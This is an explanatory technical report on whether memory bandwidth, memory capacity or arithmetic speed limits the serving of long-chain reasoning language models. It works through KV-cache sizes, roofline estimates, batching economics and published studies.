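# Reasoning models since 2024 and the hardware that limits them: memory or arithmetic

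## How a language model writes, and which parts of the chip it uses

Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of intermediate text before giving a final answer. Since the first prominent one appeared in September 2024, much of the growth in what language models can do has come from letting them write more. The main hardware limit on further gains could therefore be memory bandwidth (the bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units), memory capacity (the bytes the memory can hold), arithmetic speed, or the delay each time chips exchange results.

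That first model was OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy improved with more training and with more time spent generating, according to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That model's answers also grew longer as its scores rose.

### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Most of the computation is multiplication by the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Nearly all current models are Transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer's two main parts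 are attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

A language model works in two phases. In prefill, it processes all its input tokens at once. In decode, it has to generate its output one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

Attention uses information about every earlier token. In each layer, every token has a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The layer compares the newest token with all the earlier keys, then adds up the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. Recomputing all the keys and values at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the system stores them in the KV cache. Prefill fills the cache for the input. Each decode step then reads the whole cache and adds one entry, so the cache grows with every token of a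 reasoning model's chain.

Reasoning models spend almost all of their running time in decode because their chains are long. A typical chat answer is about 500 tokens long, while a reasoning chain can exceed 10,000. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that systems running reasoning workloads spent more than 99% of their time in decode.

Training a reasoning model also involves a lot of decode. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task (rollouts), a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, each round of generation produced 8,192 rollouts. DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens at first and at 65,536 later in the run.

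### Where the weights and the cache sit

The weights and the KV cache are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, connected to it through a layer of silicon underneath. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor (GPU) from 2022, has 80 GB of HBM, according to Stanford's CS149 course slides (2025).

A chip has to move data from HBM to its arithmetic units before it can compute with it, and its fast on-chip memory is too small to hold much of a model. An H100 has about 50 MB of on-chip cache, while a model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB, roughly 300 times as much. The chip therefore has to read the weights from HBM again at every decode step.

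During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the chip uses each weight it loads from memory 1,000 times, once for every token. During decode for a single user, it uses each weight only once before overwriting it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, trace much of the inefficiency of current hardware to this difference. Chip designers built GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) for training, which resembles prefill but not decode, and then scaled them down to run finished models.

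### The roofline rule

Engineers put numbers on this with the roofline model. A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so a step lasts at least as long as the slower of the two jobs:

step time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

FLOP/s means arithmetic operations per second, and a chip's data sheet gives the peak. If memory transfers and arithmetic do not overlap at all, a step takes the sum of their times, which is at most twice the longer one. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives this bound. It explains why estimating a step's time from the longer job alone is useful, even though the rule is crude.

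Whether arithmetic or memory traffic limits a computation depends on two ratios. The computation's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte moved. The chip's balance point is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its balance point is about 295 operations per byte. A computation with a lower intensity leaves arithmetic units idle, and one with a higher intensity leaves bandwidth unused. Other chips have similar balance points at 16 bits. Google's TPU v5e is at about 240, and *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives about 280 for Nvidia's newer B200.

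To calculate the intensity of decode, suppose the chip multiplies the vectors of B tokens, each D numbers long, by a weight matrix of D × F numbers stored at 2 bytes each. This takes 2BDF operations, since each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. When B is much smaller than D and F, nearly all the memory traffic comes from reading the matrix, which takes up 2DF bytes. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives an intensity of about B operations per byte.

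At 2 bytes per weight, arithmetic intensity is the number of tokens that share one read of the weights. imec calculates two extremes for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Multiplying it by a single vector gives 1 operation per byte, and multiplying it by another matrix of the same size gives 1,365. Decode for one user is a multiplication by a single vector, so its intensity is far below any current chip's balance point, while prefill of a long prompt multiplies by a matrix and is well above it.

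### One user on one H100

When a single user runs the 8-billion-parameter model on a whole H100, each decode step reads 16 GB of parameters (also called weights), which takes about 4.8 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. Each weight needs two operations, and the total of 16 billion takes about 0.016 milliseconds at 990 TFLOP/s. Reading therefore takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, and the arithmetic units are busy for about 0.3% of the step.

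The user gets at most about 210 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-token chat answer takes 2.4 seconds and a 10,000-token reasoning chain takes 48 seconds. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would halve the wait, but doubling its FLOP/s would not shorten it, because the arithmetic already finishes long before the next weights arrive. Prefill for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 16 milliseconds on the same chip, most of it spent on arithmetic, while writing 1,000 tokens takes nearly five seconds.

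The numbers differ on newer chips, but the pattern is the same. One Nvidia B300 GPU, serving one user, generated 523 tokens per second with a model that *Exstill* (2026) used for comparison. At that speed, a chain of 2,000 tokens delays the answer by about 3.8 seconds.

All these roofline times are minimums. An H100 or B200 usually reaches 80–85% of its peak arithmetic speed, according to Austin and colleagues, but the gap can be much larger in a full system. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a roofline model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open model, on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the systems reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of peak bandwidth, and each step had an additional fixed overhead of 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because the fit could not separate out the time GPUs spent exchanging data. The overhead is as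 long as the entire weight read in the single-user example, so the simple rule omits a large part of the time when steps are short.

### Why providers serve many users at once

A provider would lose money on a chip that did arithmetic 0.3% of the time. The remedy is to generate text for many users together. The number of sequences that a system generates at the same time is the batch size, and in each step the chip reads the weights once and applies them to the newest token of every sequence. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time per token for the simplest case, one chip and short texts, as

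time per token = the larger of (bytes per weight × weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × weights × batch size ÷ FLOP/s)

Batch size appears only in the arithmetic term. Adding users therefore costs nothing in time until the two terms are equal, which happens at

batch size = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

For the H100 at 2 bytes per weight, that comes to about 300 sequences. Up to that point, every user gets about 210 tokens per second (the per-user speed), while the total over all users (the throughput) rises from 210 to roughly 62,000 tokens per second, and the cost per token falls by a factor of about 300. Beyond 300 sequences, each additional user slows everyone down and the cost per token stays the same. Erdil concludes that a provider with enough customers should fill each chip to exactly this batch size and send any further requests to another chip.

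The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a model ten times as large needs the same batch, provided that it fits in memory. The batch does depend on the number format. Storing weights in 1 byte instead of 2 halves the time to read them, which also halves the batch needed if the arithmetic stays at 16 bits. If the chip also calculates in 8 bits, at about double the speed, the batch returns to roughly its old size. It is also roughly that size when the chip stores weights and calculates in 4 bits. Epoch AI lists 720,000 TFLOP/s and 576 TB/s for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, or 1,250 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, so the formula gives about 310 sequences.

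In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small part of the weights, and different tokens use different parts. Such a model therefore needs larger batches than one that uses all its weights for every token. If each token uses a tenth of the weights and the choices are spread evenly, the batch must hold about ten times as many sequences for each weight to be used as often.

The important quantity is the number of tokens processed per read of the weights, whether those tokens come from one text or many. Speculative decoding raises this number by having a small model guess the next few tokens with little computation. The main model then checks them all in one pass, much as in prefill. Gschwind (2025) reports in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that speedups of at least two times are common.

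The two ways of generating more text for a problem therefore load the hardware differently. A system can generate many attempts in parallel and take the most common answer, as OpenAI did with 64 samples from o1 in some of its tests. Those 64 attempts form a batch and share every read of the weights. A system can also generate a single chain 64 times as long, but each token then has to wait for the one before, so only other users' requests can fill the batch.

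### The reads that users cannot share

Erdil's simplest case leaves out the KV cache, which is reasonable for short texts and badly wrong for long ones. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens × sequences

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Attention runs as several parallel units called heads. The KV heads are those with their own keys and values, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the totals for one sequence: 537 MB at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at about 128,000, when the cache is larger than the model.

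Every user's text is different, so every user has a separate cache, and the chip must read all of them at each step. Batching spreads the cost of reading the weights over many users and does nothing for the cost of reading the caches. Applying the roofline rule to Llama 3 8B on one H100, with 4,096 tokens of text per user, gives these times:

| Sequences in the batch | Reading weights (ms) | Reading KV caches (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
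|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 203 | 203 |
| 32 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 101 | 3,200 |
| 119 | 4.8 | 19.1 | 2.2 | 42 | 5,000 |

The table stops at 119 because the memory is then full. The weights take 16 of the 80 GB, and the rest holds at most 119 caches, assuming nothing else needs space. The batch of 300 that would have balanced the chip does not fit, and it would not balance the chip even if it did, because the caches also take time to read. Every thousand tokens of text add about 0.04 milliseconds of cache reading per sequence, against 0.016 milliseconds for that sequence's share of the weight arithmetic. Once the texts are a little over 400 tokens long, a length that a reasoning chain reaches almost at once, each extra sequence adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so no batch size makes arithmetic the limit for this model on this chip.

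*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) analyzes a single decode step to explain why larger batches don't help with attention. For each cached number, attention performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, which depends on how many heads share a key. In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each key, so attention performs about 4 operations per byte, regardless of the number of users or the length of their texts. The H100 needs 295 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. Patel and Singh also conclude that, in Transformers generally, memory bandwidth limits attention during decode at any batch size.

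The same cache also takes up memory capacity. With 10,000 tokens per user, only 48 sequences fit on the H100 beside the weights, and total throughput drops to about 2,000 tokens per second. A serving system may fit even fewer, because the length of a reasoning chain isn't known in advance. *Gossamer* (2026), which presents a method for compressing the caches of reasoning models, addresses systems that reserve space for the full expected length, which limits the batch size and therefore throughput. A smaller cache lets more users fit in memory and reduces the amount of data read at each step.

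The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design, and Llama 3 8B is an older model. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, needs about 33 kilobytes per token, a quarter of what Llama 3 8B needs, even though it is more than a hundred times larger. Epoch AI assumes that the provider stores the cache in 8-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of two. The rest comes from the model's design, which caches a compressed version of the keys and values but requires extra attention arithmetic during decode. The threshold of 400 tokens is therefore specific to one model on one chip, and a different design can change it substantially.

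### Four views of what sets the pace

Engineers and analysts have drawn four different conclusions from these mechanics. Ma and Patterson put memory first, because decode depends on bandwidth, large models and caches depend on capacity, and long reasoning chains strain both. Others emphasize arithmetic speed, because a busy provider can fill idle arithmetic units with the prefill of other requests. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs serving Kimi K2.6 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 simultaneous users, if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A third group focuses on the delay within each step, because dividing a model among many chips shortens the reads but forces the chips to exchange results repeatedly. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) find in *Efficient LLM Inference* that each exchange must take about a microsecond or the extra bandwidth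 is wasted. The fourth view is that no limit lasts long, because designers keep changing both the models and the chips, for example by compressing the cache, as in *Gossamer*, or building a processor around decode, as in *Exstill*.

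## The view that memory bandwidth and capacity set the pace

Ma and Patterson, both of Google, call decode "inherently memory bound" and expect current trends in language models to make it more so. They list six trends and the hardware quantities each one strains. They say reasoning models strain memory capacity and bandwidth, as do mixture-of-experts models, long inputs, models that handle images and sound, and models that look up documents before they answer. They see a need for more arithmetic only in diffusion, where a model drafts all its tokens at once and then refines them. Reasoning models can also increase communication delay indirectly, because more memory can mean more chips, and messages then have further to travel. They regard arithmetic as relatively easy to add, so the hardware research they propose is all about memory and the links between chips.

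Reasoning has quickly lengthened model outputs. In *Reimagining LLM Inference Infrastructure with Memory-Centric KV Cache Servers*, Kiyawat and Skadron (2026) cite 2023 records from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which the median output was 100 to 200 tokens. They write that by 2025, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 routinely generated 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. They argue that data centers are responding to a memory problem by building facilities full of GPUs.

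Ma and Patterson accept that batching makes decode less memory bound, but long chains leave room for only a small batch.

### How capacity limits the batch

Llama 3.1 8B has the same layers and heads as the Llama 3 8B of the earlier examples, so it also needs about 131 KB of cache per token. A 32,000-token chain takes up 4.2 GB. On an 80 GB H100, the weights leave room for about 488,000 tokens of cache, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*. That is enough for 15 chains, but the arithmetic units would need about 300 to be fully used.

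With 15 chains at full length, each decode step spends 4.8 milliseconds reading weights and 18.8 milliseconds reading caches. The arithmetic takes about half a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are busy for about 2% of the step.

The count of 15 is a little low. Chains that started at different times are on average at half their final length, so a system that allocates memory in small blocks as each chain grows could hold about 30. Most serving software now works this way. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* cites measurements in which reserving memory for the full length in advance wasted 60 to 80% of the cache memory, while allocating it in small blocks wasted less than 4%. Even so, 30 is a tenth of what the arithmetic units need.

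Capacity is what blocks the large batch here, but adding capacity alone would not help much. The roofline rule gives these figures for an H100 and three imaginary variants of it, with every chain at 32,000 tokens:

| Memory and bandwidth | Chains that fit | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s (the real chip) | 15 | 42 | 640 |
| 160 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 34 | 21 | 720 |
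| 1,270 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 300 | 2.6 | 790 |
| 80 GB, 6.7 TB/s | 15 | 85 | 1,270 |

Doubling the capacity raises total throughput by 13% and halves each user's speed, while doubling the bandwidth doubles both. Each new token requires reading 4.2 GB of its own chain's cache, and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s allows about 800 such reads per second, however many chains are in memory. So for a small model with long chains, bandwidth is a much tighter limit than capacity. Capacity matters more when the weights are large compared with the caches, because each additional user then shares the large read of the weights.

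### When the cache outweighs the weights

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* generalizes this kind of calculation by extending the basic formula for cache size to include the fraction of tokens kept, an allowance for wasted space and a sharing factor that divides the total. The sharing factor is above 1 when several requests begin with the same text and can use one copy of its cache. Each method of shrinking the cache changes one term. For example, storing values in fewer bits reduces the bytes per value, and discarding old tokens reduces the fraction kept. With any of these methods, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text unless the system caps the number of tokens it keeps.

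The traffic crossover is the length of text at which a decode step reads as many bytes of cache as of weights:

crossover length = weight bytes ÷ (batch size × cache bytes per token)

For Meta's Llama 3 models with 2-byte numbers, the crossover lengths in tokens are:

| Model | 1 sequence | 32 sequences | 256 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 122,500 | 3,800 | 480 |
| Llama 3 70B | 427,200 | 13,400 | 1,700 |
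| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,570,000 | 49,000 | 6,100 |

With a larger batch, cache reads overtake weight reads at shorter text lengths. If an H100 had to read only the weights, a batch of roughly 300 sequences would balance its arithmetic and memory bandwidth. At that batch size, Llama 3 70B's cache reads exceed its weight reads once the texts are longer than 1,400 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the model performs at most 11.3 operations per byte at any batch size, while a B200 needs 281 to use its arithmetic fully.

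There is also a capacity crossover, the length at which one sequence's cache fills the memory left beside the weights:

maximum length = (memory − weight bytes) ÷ cache bytes per token

For Llama 3 70B on a 192 GB B200, this is 159,000 tokens. On an H100 the weights alone do not fit.

The two crossovers separate three regimes. With short texts, weight reads dominate and shrinking the cache barely helps. As texts get longer, cache reads dominate, so shrinking the cache speeds up decode almost in proportion to the bytes saved. Beyond the capacity crossover, the provider has to add chips or move part of the cache to slower memory. Because of these differences, storing Llama 3 70B's cache in 2 bits per value at 128,000 tokens speeds up decode by 1.25 times for one sequence and by 4.82 times for 32.

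A single chip cannot always reach the middle regime. Cache reads can exceed weight reads only if the caches in memory are larger than the weights, so the weights must fill less than half of the memory. Llama 3 8B easily meets that condition on an H100. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 of a B200's 192 GB, so the chip runs out of memory before cache reads can exceed weight reads, and the 32-sequence example needs eight B200s. All these figures come from data sheets and assume that chips reach their full bandwidth, so they are upper bounds on speed, not measured timings.

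### *Kinetics*: counting memory in the price of accuracy

Generating more tokens per second is useful here only if it improves the answers. The most direct evidence comes from *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies of inference-time scaling compared mixes of model size and output length to find the most accurate for a given number of arithmetic operations. A model a third as large can generate about three times as many tokens with the same number of operations. *Kinetics* makes the same comparison but also counts memory reads.

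Their cost model follows a single chain. Suppose the prompt has L_in tokens, the output has L_out, the model has P weights, and each token adds D numbers to the cache. When the model has written t tokens, the next step reads a cache of L_in + t tokens. Adding this up over the whole output, at 2 bytes per number, gives

bytes read = 2 × D × L_in × L_out + D × L_out²

The second term grows with the square of the output length, because a longer chain has more steps and each later step reads more. The model leaves out the reading of weights, on the assumption that a large batch shares it. The arithmetic is

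operations = 2 × P × L_out + r × D × (2 × L_in × L_out + L_out²)

where r is the number of heads that share each key and value. If the model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt adds its own costs, except that all of them share the reads of the prompt's cache.

To add bytes to operations, they convert both into "equivalent FLOPs":

equivalent FLOPs = operations + balance point × bytes read

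On a B200, reading one byte therefore takes as long as about 281 operations. Adding the two times assumes that reading and arithmetic do not overlap. When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted only the longer time, as in the roofline rule, the results changed little and slightly favored larger models.

Small models lose much of their efficiency advantage when memory is included, because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of a family of open models from Alibaba, takes up 1.2 GB, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. The cache of the family's 32-billion-parameter model takes up only 8 GB for the same text. Doubling the number of weights in this family enlarges the cache by 18% on average.

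Sadhukhan and colleagues say that attention takes 10 to 1,000 times the hardware resources of the weight arithmetic once a chain of thought passes 4,096 tokens. That seems too high for the largest model, the 32B. With a short prompt and 8,192 tokens of output, their formula gives a ratio of only about 5 for that model, compared with about 110 for the 0.6B.

The experiments used Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In one set of experiments, each model wrote a single chain of reasoning per problem, with a length limit that ranged from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. In another, each model tried each problem up to 32 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. This scoring is the best case for repeated attempts because it assumes a perfect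 checker. The team then used the lengths of the models' outputs to calculate the computing resources required, and looked for the best accuracy at each level of resources.

Every model size was the best choice over a meaningful range of budgets when only arithmetic was counted. When memory was included, the 0.6B model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible, and the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at accuracies below 40%. Only the 14B and 32B models gained enough from chains above 10,000 tokens to justify the extra resources. The advice is therefore to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before using longer chains or more attempts. Following it reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

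Most of the difference comes from how many tokens the 4B model can generate for the cost of 8,000 tokens from the 14B model. Counting only arithmetic, it can generate about 24,000, which is enough for most of the tasks. Once cache reads dominate the cost, it can generate only about 9,000.

The threshold varies by model family, falling from 14 billion parameters to 7 billion in a second family of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The 7B model in that family has an unusually small cache, and the 14B model needs 3.4 times as much cache with only twice as many weights. This supports the memory explanation, because the best model size changed with cache size.

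Sadhukhan and colleagues also recommend sparse attention, in which each new token reads only a limited number of cached tokens. If that number is fixed, the squared term becomes linear. An idealized version that always found the most relevant tokens, with no overhead, raised the share of AIME problems solved by 50 to 60 percentage points at low budgets and by about 5 at high ones. A practical version, which selects whole blocks of tokens, gained 45 points at low budgets and matched ordinary attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. This kind of sparse attention saves bandwidth but not capacity, because the unread tokens stay in memory in case a later step needs them.

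Memory capacity has to be counted separately from bandwidth. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) compares reasoning accuracy with the total memory that weights and cache occupy. That total grows linearly with chain length because the chip stores each token's cache entry once, although it reads the entry again at every later step.

### What timed runs show

*Kinetics* mostly calculates resource use instead of measuring it, and its speed tests timed individual layers rather than a complete serving system. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) timed whole responses. It made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write up to a million tokens by blocking the token that ends an answer. On vLLM, a widely used serving program, a 128,000-token response took 1.24 times as long as predicted by a straight line fitted to short responses. A million-token response took 1.80 times as long as predicted by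 a straight line from the 131,000-token result.

The squared term therefore exists, but for one user it adds only about a quarter at 128,000 tokens. According to Feng and colleagues, that is the longest response GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5 allow. The result is compatible with *Kinetics*, which assumes a large batch. Users in a batch share each reading of the weights. For a lone user, the weights are read for that user alone, and this linear term outweighs the squared one.

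Feng and colleagues define a break length, at which the two costs are equal. If we ignore fixed overheads and differences in how efficiently the chip reads each kind of data, it is twice the traffic crossover. For Llama 3 8B, the break length is 245,000 tokens for a single user and about 7,700 in a batch of 32, and many reasoning chains exceed the second figure.

Providers usually charge the same for every output token, but later tokens take longer to produce, so responses beyond some length lose money. Batching increases that length, but only up to a limit, because the server still has to read a separate cache for each chain. In one of the team's tests, 1% of the requests had extremely long responses and kept the server busy about 100 times as long as the ordinary requests that arrived with them.

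Other timings fit the bandwidth view less well. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, ran reasoning models on mathematics problems with outputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Spreading a 14B model over four GPUs quadruples the available bandwidth, so if bandwidth alone had set the pace, responses would have been close to four times faster. They were only 1.7 times faster on average, and a 1.5B model ran more slowly on several GPUs than on one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the lost time went into synchronization. These were small models on 2025 software.

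### Paying for idle arithmetic

Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that the same mismatch makes buyers pay for arithmetic they may not be able to use. A buyer needs enough memory to hold the model, and fast memory comes attached to arithmetic units. An H100 has 12.4 TFLOP/s for every gigabyte of memory. DeepSeek-R1, at 4 bits per weight, takes up about 400 GB, so even one user needs a server with eight H100s, which costs about $350,000.

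R1's mixture-of-experts design makes it harder to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. Each token passes through only 8 of a layer's 256 experts, so the batch must be 32 times as large. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 needs 148 users to fill its arithmetic units when it runs an ordinary model with 4-bit weights, but about 4,700 when it runs R1.

They estimate that the eight-GPU server has memory for about 2,200 sequences of 32,000 tokens, which looks far too high. R1 caches 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At 2 bytes per number, a sequence of that length takes up 2.2 GB, so the 240 GB left after loading the weights can hold only about 100. The lower figure strengthens their point that a single server cannot reach the batch size it needs.

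Yuan and Long calculate that such a server uses about 0.6% of its arithmetic capacity in practice. When it serves 16 users at a comfortable speed, its tokens cost $21 per million. On a cluster of 96 H100s, which spreads the experts over many chips and serves thousands of users, they cost $0.26 per million. Clusters of this kind use 20 to 25% of their arithmetic capacity, and Yuan and Long attribute almost all of the 80-fold difference in cost to this higher use.

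So the argument applies to hospitals, governments or companies that want to run a large model for a few people, and much less to large AI developers, as Yuan and Long acknowledge. They argue for one product, Skymizer's HTX-301 chip, which has cheap memory and little arithmetic capacity, and they thank the company's chief executive for help with the chip's prices and specifications. Even by their figures, the chip produces tokens at $12 per million, 46 times the cluster's cost.

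The cluster's price may not hold for very long chains, however, because it depends on each GPU generating 2,787 tokens per second. At that rate, an H100 running at peak bandwidth can read at most 1.2 GB per generated token, or about 17,000 tokens of R1's cache if reading the weights took no time. A chain averages half its final length during generation, so chains of more than about 34,000 tokens would have to run more slowly unless the provider stored the cache in fewer bits.

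Kiyawat and Skadron's cost comparison relies even more on small batches. They calculate that 19 H100s running R1 generate 679 tokens per second and conclude that memory modules with built-in processors could do the work for a fortieth of the price. They assume the system reads 75 GB for every token, 74 GB of weights and 1 GB of cache, so no two users ever share a read. The result is 36 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 2,787 in the cluster Yuan and Long describe.

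### Newer attention and longer prompts

The rule that batching cannot make attention fully use a chip's arithmetic capacity is based on models like Llama 3, in which four or eight heads share each key and value. DeepSeek's models use latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token in each layer for all 128 heads to share. This sharing raises the arithmetic intensity, and *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) explains that using the same vector as both key and value roughly doubles it.

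The result is close to two operations per byte for each head. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) infers that DeepSeek chose the number of heads to match the H100's balance point of 295 operations per byte. The formulas in *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) give 242 operations per byte at 16 bits, 15 times as many as for a comparable model with 8 KV heads. At 242 operations per byte, an H100 takes almost as long to compute attention as to read the data for it, so doubling the bandwidth would speed up attention by only about 20%.

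Whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic is the limit depends on the chip. *GQLA* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek's attention comes close to the balance point between the two on Nvidia's H800 when each step processes one token per sequence. If the step also processes a second, predicted token, arithmetic becomes the limit. On the H20, which has less arithmetic capacity relative to its bandwidth, arithmetic is the limit in both cases.

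This weakens *Kinetics* as evidence that bandwidth sets the pace, though not necessarily its advice on model size. Sadhukhan and colleagues point out that latent attention shrinks the cache by a constant factor and does not reduce the arithmetic of attention. The load on the chip therefore still grows with the square of a chain's length, but that load includes arithmetic as well as memory reads. Memory capacity also remains a constraint, since R1's server can hold only about 100 long chains even with a compressed cache.

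*Kinetics* also assumes that outputs are much longer than prompts. That is true of competition mathematics, where a problem takes up a few lines and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 23,000 tokens on average, but not of a model that reads a large body of code and then writes a short change. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* estimates that a B200 needs 25 seconds of prefill for a 128,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B, a time set by arithmetic. In the same 25 seconds, it could write about 1,100 tokens for that user. Even here, providers can use memory capacity to avoid some of the arithmetic, by keeping the caches of texts they have already processed. Kiyawat and Skadron cite reuse rates of 50 to 90% in production.

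## The view that arithmetic speed still sets the pace

The memory view is based mainly on decode. A busy provider also has to process prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and it can do that work on the same chips while they wait for memory. According to the arithmetic view, a well-run service does this until none of its arithmetic units are idle.

This view starts from an idea that predates reasoning models. The 2023 blog post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* already relied on large batches to use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. It assumed that each user's cached data was small compared with the model, which was reasonable for the short chats of 2023.

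Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *NanoFlow*, extended the argument to whole services. They accept that memory limits attention during decode, but find that arithmetic limits serving as a whole for most common workloads. Their cost model assumes that the provider fills the memory with as many requests as fit. Each step then reads the whole memory once. It also processes one new token for every request in decode, plus some of the prompt tokens waiting for prefill:

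memory time = memory capacity ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × weights × tokens in the step ÷ FLOP/s

Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, can run on eight A100s, the GPU generation before the H100. Reading their full memory takes 40 milliseconds. If requests average 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, about 1,200 of them fit in memory beside the weights. Each step writes one token per request and processes an average of two prompt tokens for each token written, or about 3,700 tokens in total. The arithmetic takes about 205 milliseconds, five times as long as reading the memory.

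Serving software in 2024 used only about 40% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, because it ran the arithmetic, the cache reads and the communication one after another. *NanoFlow* splits each batch into smaller ones, so that a chip can do arithmetic for one while it reads caches for another. On Llama 2 70B this raised throughput by a factor of 1.91 on average, to 68.5% of the theoretical maximum set by arithmetic. Throughput could not get that close to this maximum if memory were a much tighter limit.

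### Epoch AI's model of a 72-GPU rack

Epoch AI makes the most detailed recent case, for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. The model uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and the rack moves 576 TB per second and performs 720 PFLOP/s (720,000 TFLOP/s) on 4-bit numbers. In the main example, B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Epoch AI adds up the work for the whole batch:

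| Phase | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 ms × B | 0.9 ms + 0.0005 ms × B |
| Decode, all 1,000 steps | 0.5 ms × B | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B |

In prefill, applying the weights takes 64 billion operations per token, which comes to about 0.7 milliseconds for 8,000 tokens. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. There is little memory traffic because the rack reads the 500 GB of weights only once. In decode, the rack reads them 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Reading each user's cache adds half a millisecond over the 1,000 steps.

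Run one after the other, prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, so each leaves the other resource idle. Chunked prefill overlaps them. The server cuts waiting prompts into pieces and adds a piece to each decode step, so that a single read of the weights serves both the users' newest tokens and a few thousand prompt tokens. The time for a batch then depends on whichever resource has more work in total:

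batch time = the larger of 1.5 ms × B and 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B

Memory time and arithmetic time are equal at about 870 users. Each additional user raises throughput until then because memory is the limit, but beyond that point arithmetic is the limit and throughput stays flat. At 870 users the batch takes 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds if prefill and decode alternate.

With prompts included, far fewer users are needed to reach the crossover. The weight arithmetic takes as long as reading Kimi's weights when about 9,800 tokens share each read. Decode alone would need about 9,800 users to supply those tokens, but about 1,090 are enough when every output token comes with eight prompt tokens. Counting attention as well lowers the number to 870.

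The formula overstates the overlap. Prompt pieces and decode tokens can share the weight multiplications, but every request has its own cache, so the attention calculations have to run separately. Epoch AI says this matters little at 8,000 input tokens but more at greater lengths, and includes the effect in its detailed figures.

With 25,000 input tokens, the crossover falls to about 130 users. Prefill arithmetic for the weights alone takes 2.2 milliseconds per user, while reading that user's cache over 1,000 decode steps takes about 1.5 milliseconds. Attention arithmetic in prefill also grows with the square of the prompt's length, so with longer prompts, arithmetic becomes the limit at fewer users.

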